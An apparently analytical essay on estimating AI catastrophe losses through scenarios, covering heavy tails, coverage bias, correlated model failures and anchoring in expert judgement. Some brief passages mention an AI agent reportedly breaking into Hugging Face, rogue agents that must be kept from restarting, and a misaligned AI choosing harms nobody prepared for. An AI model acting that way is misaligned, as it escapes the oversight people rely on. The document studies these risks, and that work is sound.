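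The largest events are hard to find. A thousand events drawn at random have about a 10% chance of including any of the worst 0.01%. A sample that misses them all underestimates the expected loss by 43% on average. This is a good reason to choose scenarios deliberately, since a random sample would consist almost entirely of small events, but it also means that a mistake in the choice can greatly distort the estimate. If α is 1 or lower, the expected loss is infinite, and no finite list of scenarios can approximate it.

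A scenario set could be within a transport distance of only $100 million of the true distribution and still leave out a trillion-dollar catastrophe. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a result in which the worst case within a distance r of a known distribution moves a small share q of the probability by r/q. If r is $100 million and q is one in 10,000, that share moves by $1 trillion.

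Heavy tails can also make choices unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues constructed a case with two options, one of which truly has the lower tail average. An analyst who estimates both averages from n past losses may find that replacing a single loss reverses the choice. The probability of such a reversal falls no faster than about n^(1 − p), apart from a logarithmic factor, where p is a number between 1 and 2 that is lower when the tail is heavier. If p is close to 1, collecting more data hardly helps. They proved this for a specially built example, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are. But an AI analyst has few large losses to work with, and one more could well change which safeguard looks best.

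### Enough to make the right choice

Many users of scenarios don't need the loss distribution at all. They need to know which of two or three options is best, and for that a set only has to rank the options as the full distribution would. If it gets the ranking wrong, the cost of the mistake is the regret:

regret = M(F, option chosen with the set) − M(F, best option)

M is the measure the user cares about, such as the expected annual loss or the tail average, and F is the full distribution. If the set leads the user to choose the best option, the regret is zero, however wrong its estimates are.

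The three invented stories about a subway attack, hospital malware and an escaped AI agent accounted for $60 million a year out of a true expected loss of $1.46 billion. Suppose a developer has to choose between two equally expensive filters that block questions about nerve agents. One would remove three-quarters of the $20 million a year in expected losses from the subway attack, and the other would remove half. Based on the stories alone, the first filter is better by $5 million a year. If neither filter affects the other harms, those harms cancel out of the comparison, and the first filter is the right choice even though the stories miss 96% of the loss. But the developer has to know that they cancel out, because the second filter would be better if it reduced the missing $1.4 billion by just 0.4 percentage points more than the first.

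Methods for finding such sets compare scenarios by how they affect the decision. *A scenario-cluster-based and enhanced progressive hedging algorithm* (2026) takes the best decision for one scenario and calculates how much it would lose if a different scenario occurred. If the loss is small, the two scenarios belong in the same group. Applied to AI, this method might group attacks with two different viruses, because stricter checks on synthetic DNA orders would help against both. It would probably separate a crashed AI agent from a rogue one. The two may look alike to a customer whose work has stopped, but the crashed agent should restart automatically and the rogue one has to be kept from restarting. The drawback is that 1,000 scenarios require about a million comparisons.

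Comparing decisions can greatly shorten the list of scenarios. In Werner and colleagues' power grid tests, more common measures of distance often needed 25 scenarios or more to match what their own measure achieved with about five. They could check this only because they could also solve the full problem. In real use, an analyst turns to a short list because the full problem is too hard to solve, so the regret from using the list remains unknown.

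If the user cares only about the tail, most scenarios need no detail. *Problem-driven scenario generation* (Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace, 2015) defines a "risk region" that contains every outcome that would fall in the tail for at least one of the available options. All other outcomes can be merged into a single scenario without changing any option's tail average, provided the outcomes inside the region keep their original probabilities and the merged scenario falls outside it. If outcomes vary continuously, there must also be some probability just below the threshold where each option's tail begins.

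To build the set, a computer draws random outcomes, keeps those in the risk region and replaces the rest with one scenario, their average. If 95% of outcomes lie outside the region, it takes about 2,000 draws to get 100 scenarios inside it, and the final set has 101 scenarios instead of 2,000. Fairbrother and colleagues tested this method on choosing investments and got better and more stable decisions than with ordinary random sampling.

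Each new option can add outcomes to the region, so a set that works for two similar safeguards may be too small for ten very different ones. Merging the other outcomes can also distort the expected loss, which matters to anyone who cares about ordinary years as well as extreme ones. Zhuang and colleagues note that some methods of this kind require knowing the best decision before choosing the scenarios. Their method starts with a rough set, finds the best decision for it, tests that decision on the full list and uses the results to choose a better set. On a problem about how much electricity to offer for sale, repeating these steps gave a decision within 1% of the best possible.

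With AI, the difficulty is knowing where the risk region lies. Suppose a hospital group can run all its hospitals on one well-defended AI provider or divide them among three less well-defended ones. It compares the options using only cyberattacks, which is where all nine of SaferAI's models begin. (The figures below are invented.)

| | One provider | Three providers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only: expected annual loss | $20 million | $35 million |
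| Attacks only: average of the worst 1% of years | $200 million | $350 million |
| With outages: expected annual loss | $80 million | $95 million |
| With outages: average of the worst 1% of years | Just over $3 billion | Just over $1 billion |

On attacks alone, the single provider is better by both measures. But each provider also has a 2% chance a year of a long outage without an attack, which would cost the group $3 billion if every hospital relied on that provider and $1 billion if a third of them did. Outages add $60 million to the expected annual loss either way, so the attack scenarios still give the right ranking for a group that cares about the average. They give the wrong ranking for a group that could not survive a $3 billion loss, provided that outages at the three providers are independent. The research by Zurich and the University of St. Gallen gives some reason to doubt that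 they are. A single outage scenario would have corrected the ranking, but the group would have had to think of outages before it could know that they belonged in the risk region.

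## What hand-picked sets leave out

People who choose AI scenarios by hand tend to miss the same kinds of harm, such as those without a precedent or without an attacker. This is coverage bias, a systematic difference between the harms a set includes and those it leaves out. It does more damage than a random gap because no simple correction works. Suppose an analyst loses one of the eight rows of the invented event table at random, with each row equally likely to go missing. Multiplying the remaining expected loss by 8/7 would then give the right total on average. But if analysts always leave out the global pandemic, the same correction gives $6.1 billion a year instead of $10.3 billion.

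### Coverage by number, probability and loss

Coverage is the share of possible harm that a set captures, and it depends heavily on the unit of measurement. An analyst can count the event families on the list, add up their yearly rates, or add up their expected losses. The following example shows how coverage changes when one row is removed from the same table.

| Row left out | Coverage by number | Coverage by probability | Coverage by loss |
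|---|---|---|---|
| Global pandemic (rarest) | 87.5% | 99.9% | 51.5% |
| Wave of automated fraud (most frequent) | 87.5% | 43.5% | 99.0% |

A set that omits the pandemic misses only about one event in 900 but almost half of the expected annual loss, which should worry a finance ministry. Someone who staffs a complaints desk should worry about a set that omits the fraud, because it misses more than half of all events, though hardly any of the loss.

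The usual insurance figures may not show the gap. On a strict reading, the loss with a yearly probability of 0.5% is $100 billion with or without the pandemic in the table. Leaving the pandemic out changes only the part of the curve beyond that point. In years with an event of $500 billion or more, it lowers the average largest loss from about $1.4 trillion to $500 billion.

### How selection skews AI sets

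The easiest scenarios to write are those that have already happened. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", Nassim Taleb's name for the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst known event. Murray and colleagues admit that their choice of cyber scenarios favoured historically common ones. They thought this might be justified for the following 12 months, when novel attacks would probably be a fairly small part of the risk. Their example of a novel attack was an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with an AI worm. Seven months later, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face. One break-in doesn't refute a judgement about the total risk, but it did involve a new kind of attacker that none of the nine models includes.

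The record of past incidents also has gaps. *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' true exposure because other AI losses fall under cyber, liability and directors' policies. Jackson and colleagues add that public software vulnerability portals typically don't record whether AI played a part. Counting only incidents labeled as AI therefore gives too low a total.

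Pruning for plausibility removes more scenarios. SaferAI dropped hobbyist attacks on well-guarded defence sites, which makes sense given what hobbyists can do today. But one of the main worries about AI is that it will let weak attackers do what only strong ones could before, so judgements of plausibility can go out of date quickly.

The same thing happens inside a scenario. If an attacker can get into a network by several independent routes, the chance that at least one works is:

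P = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ)

Here p₁ to pₘ are the chances for the routes on the list, and p₀, the "leak" term, stands for every route the analysts did not model. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they haven't included every path. With two listed routes that each work 10% of the time, the attacker gets in 19% of the time. If unlisted routes together add another 10% chance, the true figure is 27%. (These percentages are invented.)

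Analysts also prefer what they can measure. Murray and colleagues call red-teaming and uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without AI, the most comprehensive evidence on what AI adds to a risk. They used benchmarks instead because these are cheap and widely available, and they accepted only those whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. They began with cyberattacks partly because these are easier to quantify. Jackson and colleagues point out that cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of attack steps, whereas biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have nothing equivalent. As a result, most published numbers concern cyberattacks, and a reader who compares only the quantified risks could easily conclude that cyberattacks are the largest.

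Many sets also favour harms with a single culprit. Carpenter and colleagues work through two stories, the Atlanta car bomb and the New York nerve agent, and both start with a terrorist. Their mathematical model divides losses into a gradual drift and sudden jumps, and their procedure deliberately ignores the drift. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues covers only catastrophic misuse and parts of loss of control, leaving out job losses and algorithmic bias. Diffuse harm can still be large. If 100 million people took medical advice from an AI model and slightly bad advice killed one in a million of them each year, 100 people a year would die without an attack or any single day that looked like a disaster (these figures are again invented).

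What a list leaves out also depends on the interests of whoever makes it. Jackson and colleagues describe strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for frontier developers to present the risks of their own systems as low, and under the European Code these developers choose the scenarios. Liability gives them another reason for caution, because a company that describes a danger before it has a remedy may face legal trouble. Workshop participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose in good faith. Insurers have different interests, and their lists have different gaps. For example, CyberCube's list has no family for loss of control. Combining developers' and insurers' lists would help, but it would not add harms that neither group has a reason to look for.

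Finally, some scenarios are too dangerous to publish in detail. Workshop participants supported sharing general findings widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. That is sensible for something like an engineered epidemic, but readers of the public version can't tell whether a developer studied a danger and withheld it or never thought of it. Carpenter and colleagues also raise the possibility that an AI system with goals its developers didn't intend might avoid the harmful actions people have prepared for and choose ones nobody has imagined. Publishing a list could then make the unlisted harms more likely, so they suggest keeping some scenarios private.

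### When a partial sum is a lower bound

Most of these biases make an estimate too low, which fits the workshop's view that many current models may in effect give only lower bounds. The 22 participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Jackson and colleagues add that coverage remains partial even in cybersecurity, which has established lists of attackers and methods, and that nobody has an objective criterion for a "sufficient" set.

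A lower bound on expected loss can justify rejecting a model but not approving it. Suppose a regulator will accept an expected loss of at most $1 billion a year from a new model. A partial estimate of $1.3 billion would justify rejecting the model, but a partial estimate of $0.3 billion would not justify approving it. Jackson and colleagues likewise consider lower bounds adequate for comparing safeguards but less suited to showing that a system is safe.

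The workshop's view was an expert judgement, and a partial sum isn't automatically a lower bound. Its error has three parts:

estimate − true total = net overestimate of the listed scenarios + double counting − omitted harm

The sum of the harm estimated for the listed scenarios is certain to be a lower bound on total harm only if the scenarios don't overlap and their combined estimate is not too high. Otherwise, it is a lower bound only if the omitted harm is large enough to offset the double counting and overestimation.

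Overlap is common in lists of AI risks. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of such risks, contains many overlapping entries. Suppose an analyst estimates yearly losses of $30 million from stolen logins and $50 million from ransomware, but both figures include the same $20 million in ransom payments. The estimates add up to $80 million, while the actual loss is $60 million. If the analyst has left out only $10 million of other harm, the true total is $70 million and the estimate is still too high.

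A single overestimate can do the same. Someone who lists only the pandemic from the event table, and puts its yearly rate at 0.01 instead of 0.001, gets an expected loss of $50 billion, almost five times the total for all eight rows.

SaferAI's estimates are more plausibly lower bounds, because several known simplifications in its models push them down. The models omit the leak term, and Murray and colleagues don't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although they expect more people to attack when attacks succeed more often. Suppose AI tools are equally likely to be weak or strong. If they are weak, there are 10 attacks a year and 10% succeed. If they are strong, there are 30 and 30% succeed. Multiplying the averages gives 20 × 20%, or 4 successful attacks a year, but the true average is 5, because 1 attack succeeds in the weak case and 9 in the strong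 case. Murray and colleagues also expect to underestimate the total if the tail is heavy.

A scenario missing from a sum of losses can only add to it, because no scenario has a negative loss. But AI can reduce the loss in some scenarios, as it did in two of SaferAI's nine, and a missing scenario might be another of these, such as one in which AI finds and repairs software flaws before criminals use them. The sum of the nine changes in risk caused by AI is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on its total effect.

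### Harms that strike together

Even a complete list with the right rates can give the wrong tail if analysts treat its scenarios as unrelated. Take two AI failures that each have a 1% chance of occurring in a year. If they are independent, both occur in 0.01% of years. Now suppose that half the occurrences of each come from a shared cause that always sets off both. That cause has a yearly chance of 0.5%, so the two failures coincide in about 0.5% of years, 50 times as often. If each failure has a yearly probability p, and a share c of its occurrences comes from the shared cause, the chance of both is roughly:

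P(both) ≈ c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²

The share of years with at least one failure falls from 1.99% to about 1.5%, so someone who tracked only that share would think the risk had fallen.

The effect is much stronger when many users rely on one AI model. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of a serious AI failure costing $5 million, the expected loss is $50 million a year. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail in a typical year, and more than 20 fail in fewer than one year in 500. If instead half of each company's risk comes from faults in the shared model that hit every user at once, about five companies fail in a typical year, but about once in 200 years all 1,000 fail, at a cost of $5 billion. An insurer with ten years of claims would have a 95% chance of never having seen such a year, and would then estimate the expected loss at about $25 million a year, half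 the true figure.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the broker Aon as saying that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but can't easily price many linked losses from a failed AI provider. Insurers can spread natural disaster risk across regions, but according to Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, the broker Gallagher Re thinks AI failures are less clearly bounded in space and time.

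The danger may be smaller than in the example. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and that frequent patches and rebuilds give hidden flaws less time to build up across the market. A fault that affects half of one provider's users is still serious, but less so than one that affects everybody.

Using several providers may help less than it seems. Two vendors may sell the same underlying model, and *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that switching between them then doesn't spread the risk of a fault in that model. Even separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share weaknesses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

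Tests of language models support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models did so more often. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

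*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies erred together more than two weak models from the same company. These results are only indirect evidence about losses, because two models that give the same wrong answer about Colombian law may still run in different data centres and go offline on different days. But insurers should worry about shared errors when they cover bad advice and faulty decisions.

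An analyst writing scenarios who asks five AI models what the list has left out may get five answers with the same gap. Agreement among SaferAI's simulated experts is likewise weaker evidence than agreement among five people would be, because one model plays all the experts.

### The Dark Speculation procedure

Carpenter and colleagues, who sort catastrophes into observed, imagined and unimagined ones, propose an institution to keep shrinking the unimagined group. Their procedure runs in rounds:

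1. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, writes a detailed story about one AI catastrophe.
2. A group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimates.
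6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

The most useful stories include a point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, so defenders can learn from them as well. In the subway story, one such point is when the terrorist asks an AI model for toxic molecules that are cheap to make. A system that noticed the request could prompt the authorities to check laboratories for the ingredients.

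To show what the process gains, Carpenter and colleagues compare it with an analyst who never speculates systematically. This analyst knows about all the observed events but notices an imagined one only with probability π. If λ is the yearly rate of the imagined event and ξ its average loss, the analyst's average error is:

bias = (π − 1) × λ × ξ

The attack on several power grids in the event table has λ = 0.01 and ξ = $100 billion, so its expected annual loss is $1 billion. An analyst with a 30% chance of thinking of it underestimates that loss by 70%, or $700 million, on average. The global pandemic has λ = 0.001 and ξ = $5 trillion, so a 10% chance of thinking of it leads to an average underestimate of $4.5 billion. Errors add across risks, so the average underestimate for these two is $5.2 billion a year.

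The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If an event occurs λ times a year on average and causes the same loss ξ every time, it adds λξ² to the variance of annual losses. The pandemic adds five times as much as the grid attack to the expected loss, but 250 times as much to the variance. Leaving out the rarest events therefore distorts the variance even more than the average loss.

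These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that events arrive independently at constant rates, although Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks may come in bursts and that one disaster can set off another. Another is that nobody forgets an event once someone has imagined it. The average loss must also be finite, and the result on variance requires the average squared loss to be finite too. For a Pareto distribution, the average loss is finite only if the exponent α is above 1, and the average squared loss only if α is above 2, so the comparison fails when the tail is heavy enough.

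The most doubtful assumption is that the underwriters are right on average. Because the true risk is unknown, the formula measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate. Suppose an imagined attack causes an expected loss of $100 million a year, but the underwriters put it at $1 billion. An analyst who counts only 30% of their figure gets $300 million. By the formula, the analyst's estimate is $700 million too low, but it is actually $200 million too high, while the underwriters' is $900 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could inflate the estimates, and rely partly on sceptical underwriters, separate from the story writers, to correct this.

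It is also unclear how the model combines several stories about the same kind of risk. One formula adds up their expected losses across rounds, and a later one averages them. If the agency wrote ten stories about biological weapons and the underwriters valued each at $100 million a year, adding would give $1 billion and averaging would give $100 million. Before publishing a total, an agency would have to decide whether to add the losses because the stories describe separate dangers, or average them because the stories are ten attempts to describe the same one.

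The model counts unimagined events as part of the total risk, but Carpenter and colleagues leave them out when comparing the speculating team with the other analyst, because neither can see them. This is fair for judging whether speculation helps, but the procedure can't show how much risk remains unimagined. If 50 rounds raised the estimated loss from $2 billion to $6 billion a year, the agency would know it had added $4 billion in newly imagined harm, but not whether the true total was $7 billion or $70 billion. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a team that speculates regularly may become overconfident and underestimate what it still hasn't imagined, while an analyst who never speculates might assume that the unknown part is very large.

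The same problem affects the decision to stop. In the model, the agency should write another story as long as the expected benefit exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. But that benefit depends on a catastrophe nobody has imagined yet, so the agency can only guess at the benefit from earlier rounds. If each new story adds less than the last, there may be few dangers left to find, or the writers may have run out of ideas.

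## How scenarios shift probability judgements

Someone has to estimate the probability of each scenario, and reading the scenario can change their estimate. Risk analysts often call this anchoring. Psychologists have found several separate effects behind it, not all of which shift estimates in the same direction.

### A number seen first

Anchoring in the strict sense requires only a number, with no story attached. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, had people watch a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. This 20-point difference was about 36% of the 55-point gap between the anchors, even though the anchors had nothing to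 do with Africa.

The anchoring effect replicates well. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated classic experiments on more than 6,000 people, found strong effects for all four anchoring questions it tried. AI scenarios contain many possible anchors. An underwriter who reads that 5,000 people rode in the contaminated subway cars may start from 5,000 when estimating deaths and adjust too little.

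Tversky and Kahneman also used anchoring to explain why people misjudge some bets. Most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90% red than on drawing a red marble in a single try from a bag that is half red, although the run of seven has only a 48% chance. But they prefer the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance. They seem to start from the 90% or the 10% and stay too close to it. If so, people will overestimate the chance of a disaster scenario that requires seven likely steps, and underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely disasters will happen.

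### Detail that makes a story seem likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which A happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often judge the more detailed story to be more probable. In July 1982 they asked 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* explains, each analyst saw only one of the statements, so nobody knowingly ranked the longer one higher.

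In one experiment with money at stake, students chose one of three sequences of coloured die rolls and won $25 if theirs came up. About two-thirds picked a sequence that was one of the others with an extra roll in front, which made it less likely to win than the shorter sequence. Critics have argued that people in such experiments may take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", but that can't explain these choices. The wording does matter, though. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had a certain combination of traits, instead of what percentage did, the share of people making the error fell from 65% to 25%.

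A better defence of the forecasters is that those who read about Poland learned of a possible cause the others may not have considered, so they could reasonably give a higher figure. On this view, the other group's mistake was a failure of imagination, which the detailed scenario partly corrected. This is also the main argument for writing AI scenarios.

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when people learn nothing new from doing so. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter win more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning, although everybody already knew that either man could win.

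Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can raise its perceived risk, regardless of the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. The scientists who publicised its hypothetical dangers won praise for their responsibility, but soon regretted speaking up as the scariest scenarios got the most publicity.

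### Branches missing from a tree

The same three psychologists had studied the opposite problem in 1978, using a fault tree for a car that won't start. They showed 93 students the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Both groups read that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. They then divided 100 failures among the branches they could see.

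| Branch | Full tree | Pruned tree | Pruned tree, if readers had allowed for the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | 26.4 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | 19.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0 | Not shown | Counted under "other" |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 46.8 |

The students' 14.0 for "other" is close to the 12.8 obtained by deleting the missing branches from the full tree and scaling the rest up to 100. They answered almost as if those branches had never existed.

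A group of 26 students who saw only the other three branches gave "other" 22.7 when it should have been 61.1. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience gave it 21.5 when it should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, while students who saw the same pruned tree gave it only 30%. But experts who miss half of the category are still a poor safeguard.

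The "right" figures come from people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on how the tree is drawn, but not which group was more accurate.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, also start from the finding that when branches are pruned from a fault tree, people don't move all of those branches' probability to "all other". They tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each would call for a different response in an AI risk assessment. Experts who can't bring the missing causes to mind need prompts. Experts who are unsure what a branch covers, and so file missing causes under the listed branches, need better definitions. Experts who trust whoever drew up the list to have included everything important need to hear how that person chose what to include.

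### Splitting a category into parts

People also give a category more total probability when they judge its parts separately. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler report that students put the chance that a death was natural at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural deaths, the estimate rose from 32% to 53%.

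Disease caused about nine-tenths of deaths in the American statistics that Slovic and colleagues quote, so splitting natural deaths into a longer list made the estimate for them more accurate, while splitting unnatural deaths made that estimate less accurate.

Tversky and Koehler explain this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of "support", s, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind:

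P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Listing the specific ways an event could happen brings more evidence for it to mind and raises its support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. In an invented example, "an AI catastrophe this decade" has a support of 1 and "no catastrophe" has 9, which gives a judged probability of 10%. If a list of ten routes to disaster doubles the support for a catastrophe, the probability rises to 18%. If a list of safeguards instead raises the support for "no catastrophe" from 9 to 12, it falls to about 8%. A campaigner who lists the routes and a developer who lists the safeguards could therefore move the same reader in opposite directions without saying anything false.

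### Whether the total is too high or too low

Taken together, these experiments suggest that people will usually overrate the scenarios on a list and underrate the residual category. The effect on the total depends on how much the list leaves out. Let L be the true chance of the listed scenarios and U the true chance of everything else. If people multiply L by a factor a, which is above 1, and U by a factor b, which is below 1, then:

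error in the total = (a − 1) × L − (1 − b) × U

In the car experiment, students who saw the first pruned tree gave the listed branches about 1.6 times their share in the full tree, and "other" about 0.3 times its proper share. These factors are rough. The students had to divide up exactly 100 failures, so their total was fixed, and the factors for AI may be quite different. The table applies the two factors to an invented case where the listed scenarios have a true chance of 1% a year and never coincide with anything unlisted.

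| True chance of unlisted events | True total | Estimated total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 17% too high |
| 1% | 2% | 1.9% | 5% too low |
| 3% | 4% | 2.5% | 38% too low |

With these factors, the estimated total is too low whenever the unlisted probability is more than about 0.86 times the listed probability. In a second study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a starting failure from any cause less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This is the only direct evidence here on the total, and it suggests that people underestimate it.

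An estimate can get the probability nearly right and still be far off on the expected loss. In the middle row, suppose listed disasters cost $1 billion each and unlisted ones $10 billion. The true expected loss is then $110 million a year, but the estimate is $46 million. For familiar harms such as fraud, the list omits little, so vivid scenarios could well make the total too high. For the tail of AI harm, the omissions are probably large enough to outweigh that effect.

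### Several scenarios can widen a range

Scenarios also affect how sure people are, which may do some good because people are often too sure. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, it misses 20% to 50% of the time. Experts do badly too. Seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay under it failed, each giving a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128.

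Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working through several contrasting scenarios can widen the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. This fits with the other experiments, because a single story draws attention to one outcome, whereas contradictory stories make it harder to believe that any of them is certain. An analyst might therefore use a set of scenarios to judge how wide the range for yearly losses should be, and still distrust the probability that readers give to any one scenario.

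Four scenarios can widen readers' estimated ranges only in the directions the scenario writers thought of, and a wider range isn't always more accurate. If all four concern cyberattacks, readers may become appropriately uncertain about ransomware but remain overconfident about outages.

### Three falsified estimates

SaferAI ran a small test of whether an expert would accept the numbers he was given. Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity reviewer a model of a ransomware attack on a small firm that contained twelve probabilities. They had changed three of the probabilities and rewritten the reasons to match. They warned him that the model might contain false values but did not say which ones.

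| Step of the attack | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting the firm's files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. The test does show that an attentive expert can catch large errors, which is reassuring for a method that relies on expert review.

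This case provides very little evidence about anchoring. Someone who notices that a number is wrong can still be pulled towards it. The reviewer's only replacement figure, 60%, is about 29% of the way from the original 50% to the false 85%. That is similar to the 36% found in the wheel-of-fortune experiment, but 60% might just as easily have been his honest opinion. To find out, SaferAI would have needed to compare him with similar reviewers who saw 50% or no number. The warning also made him more suspicious than a reviewer would normally be.

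Three successes out of three are weak evidence even of his ability to spot errors. A reviewer who catches only 37% of false values would catch three in a row about 5% of the time. Murray and colleagues don't report what he thought of the nine genuine estimates. If he had objected to nine of the twelve estimates at random, he would have had a 38% chance of including all three false ones.

Small anchoring effects matter because the method multiplies the probabilities of the steps. If an attack has six steps and anchoring raises each estimate from 50% to 60%, none of the estimates would look obviously wrong to a reviewer, but the estimated chance that the whole attack succeeds almost triples, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

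### Language models as estimators

Similar questions arise when a language model plays the role of the experts. SaferAI instructs the model to compare its estimate with a baseline, the attackers' success rate without AI. This baseline is informative, unlike a random number from a wheel, so some pull towards it is reasonable. Too much pull would make the model underestimate the effect of AI.

That could be one reason the simulated experts expected a smaller increase in risk than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues give a different reason, which is that the simulated experts were more doubtful that solving hacking-competition puzzles makes an AI useful in real attacks.

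In a check for consistency, the simulated experts' estimates based on two different cybersecurity tests came within 3.6 percentage points of each other. But the estimates would agree just as well if both stayed too close to the same baseline. A better check would be to run the language model many times with the baseline set at, say, 30% and 60%, and see how far its answers move. This is much easier with a model than with people, because each run can start without any memory of the last.

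Research on the public has so far looked more at which risks people notice than at how likely they think those risks are. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 960 Americans to scenarios from a set of 24, each about a fictional chatbot. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, such as a developer's problematic collection of data. This suggests that a list of risks gathered from the public would have gaps of its own. The study measured awareness, so its results don't show how much reading a scenario changes someone's estimate of the risk.

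### What might reduce the bias

The easiest remedy is to ask experts for an estimate before showing them a scenario. SaferAI follows a procedure called IDEA, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers and revise them before the organisers combine the results. This protects the first estimates from other people's opinions but not from the scenario, because each expert sees the full risk model before estimating anything. An organiser could start by asking for the yearly chance of any AI-enabled cyberattack that costs over $1 billion, and repeat the question at the end. A large change would show how much the result depends on the choice of scenarios, though neither answer is necessarily better, since the scenarios may have reminded the experts of something real.

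An explicit residual category is necessary but not sufficient. The students with the pruned tree had one, along with a warning that the list was incomplete, and still gave it less than a third of the probability it should have had. Asking experts to write down what might belong in the category before they estimate its probability would probably help. Splitting the category up tends to raise the probability people give it, so the organiser should split up the listed scenarios too, or risk replacing one bias with another.

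Asking independent groups for estimates helps if each group reads different scenarios. Five experts who read the same scenario share the same anchor, and averaging their answers doesn't remove it. If one group reads about epidemics and power cuts, and another about fraud and outages, the organiser can compare their estimates of the total. Agreement between two such groups is more convincing than agreement among ten people who read the same list.

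Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the people who write scenarios independent of the underwriters who price them. This makes sense, since an author has spent weeks imagining the disaster and may want it to seem important. They argue that the process can temper excessive pessimism as well as complacency, because underwriters can give an elaborate but implausible story a low probability. The experiment with the forecasters is a reason for caution, because an underwriter who reads a story "thick" with causal detail, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend, sees the same details as its author. One solution would be to give some underwriters the full story and others a two-sentence summary. Defenders could still use the full version to look for places to intervene.

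Training seems to help only a little. SaferAI gives its experts simple calibration exercises and asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds before answering questions about causes of death. When they gave odds of 50 to 1 or more that they were right, they were right 83% of the time. Those odds should mean being right at least 98% of the time.

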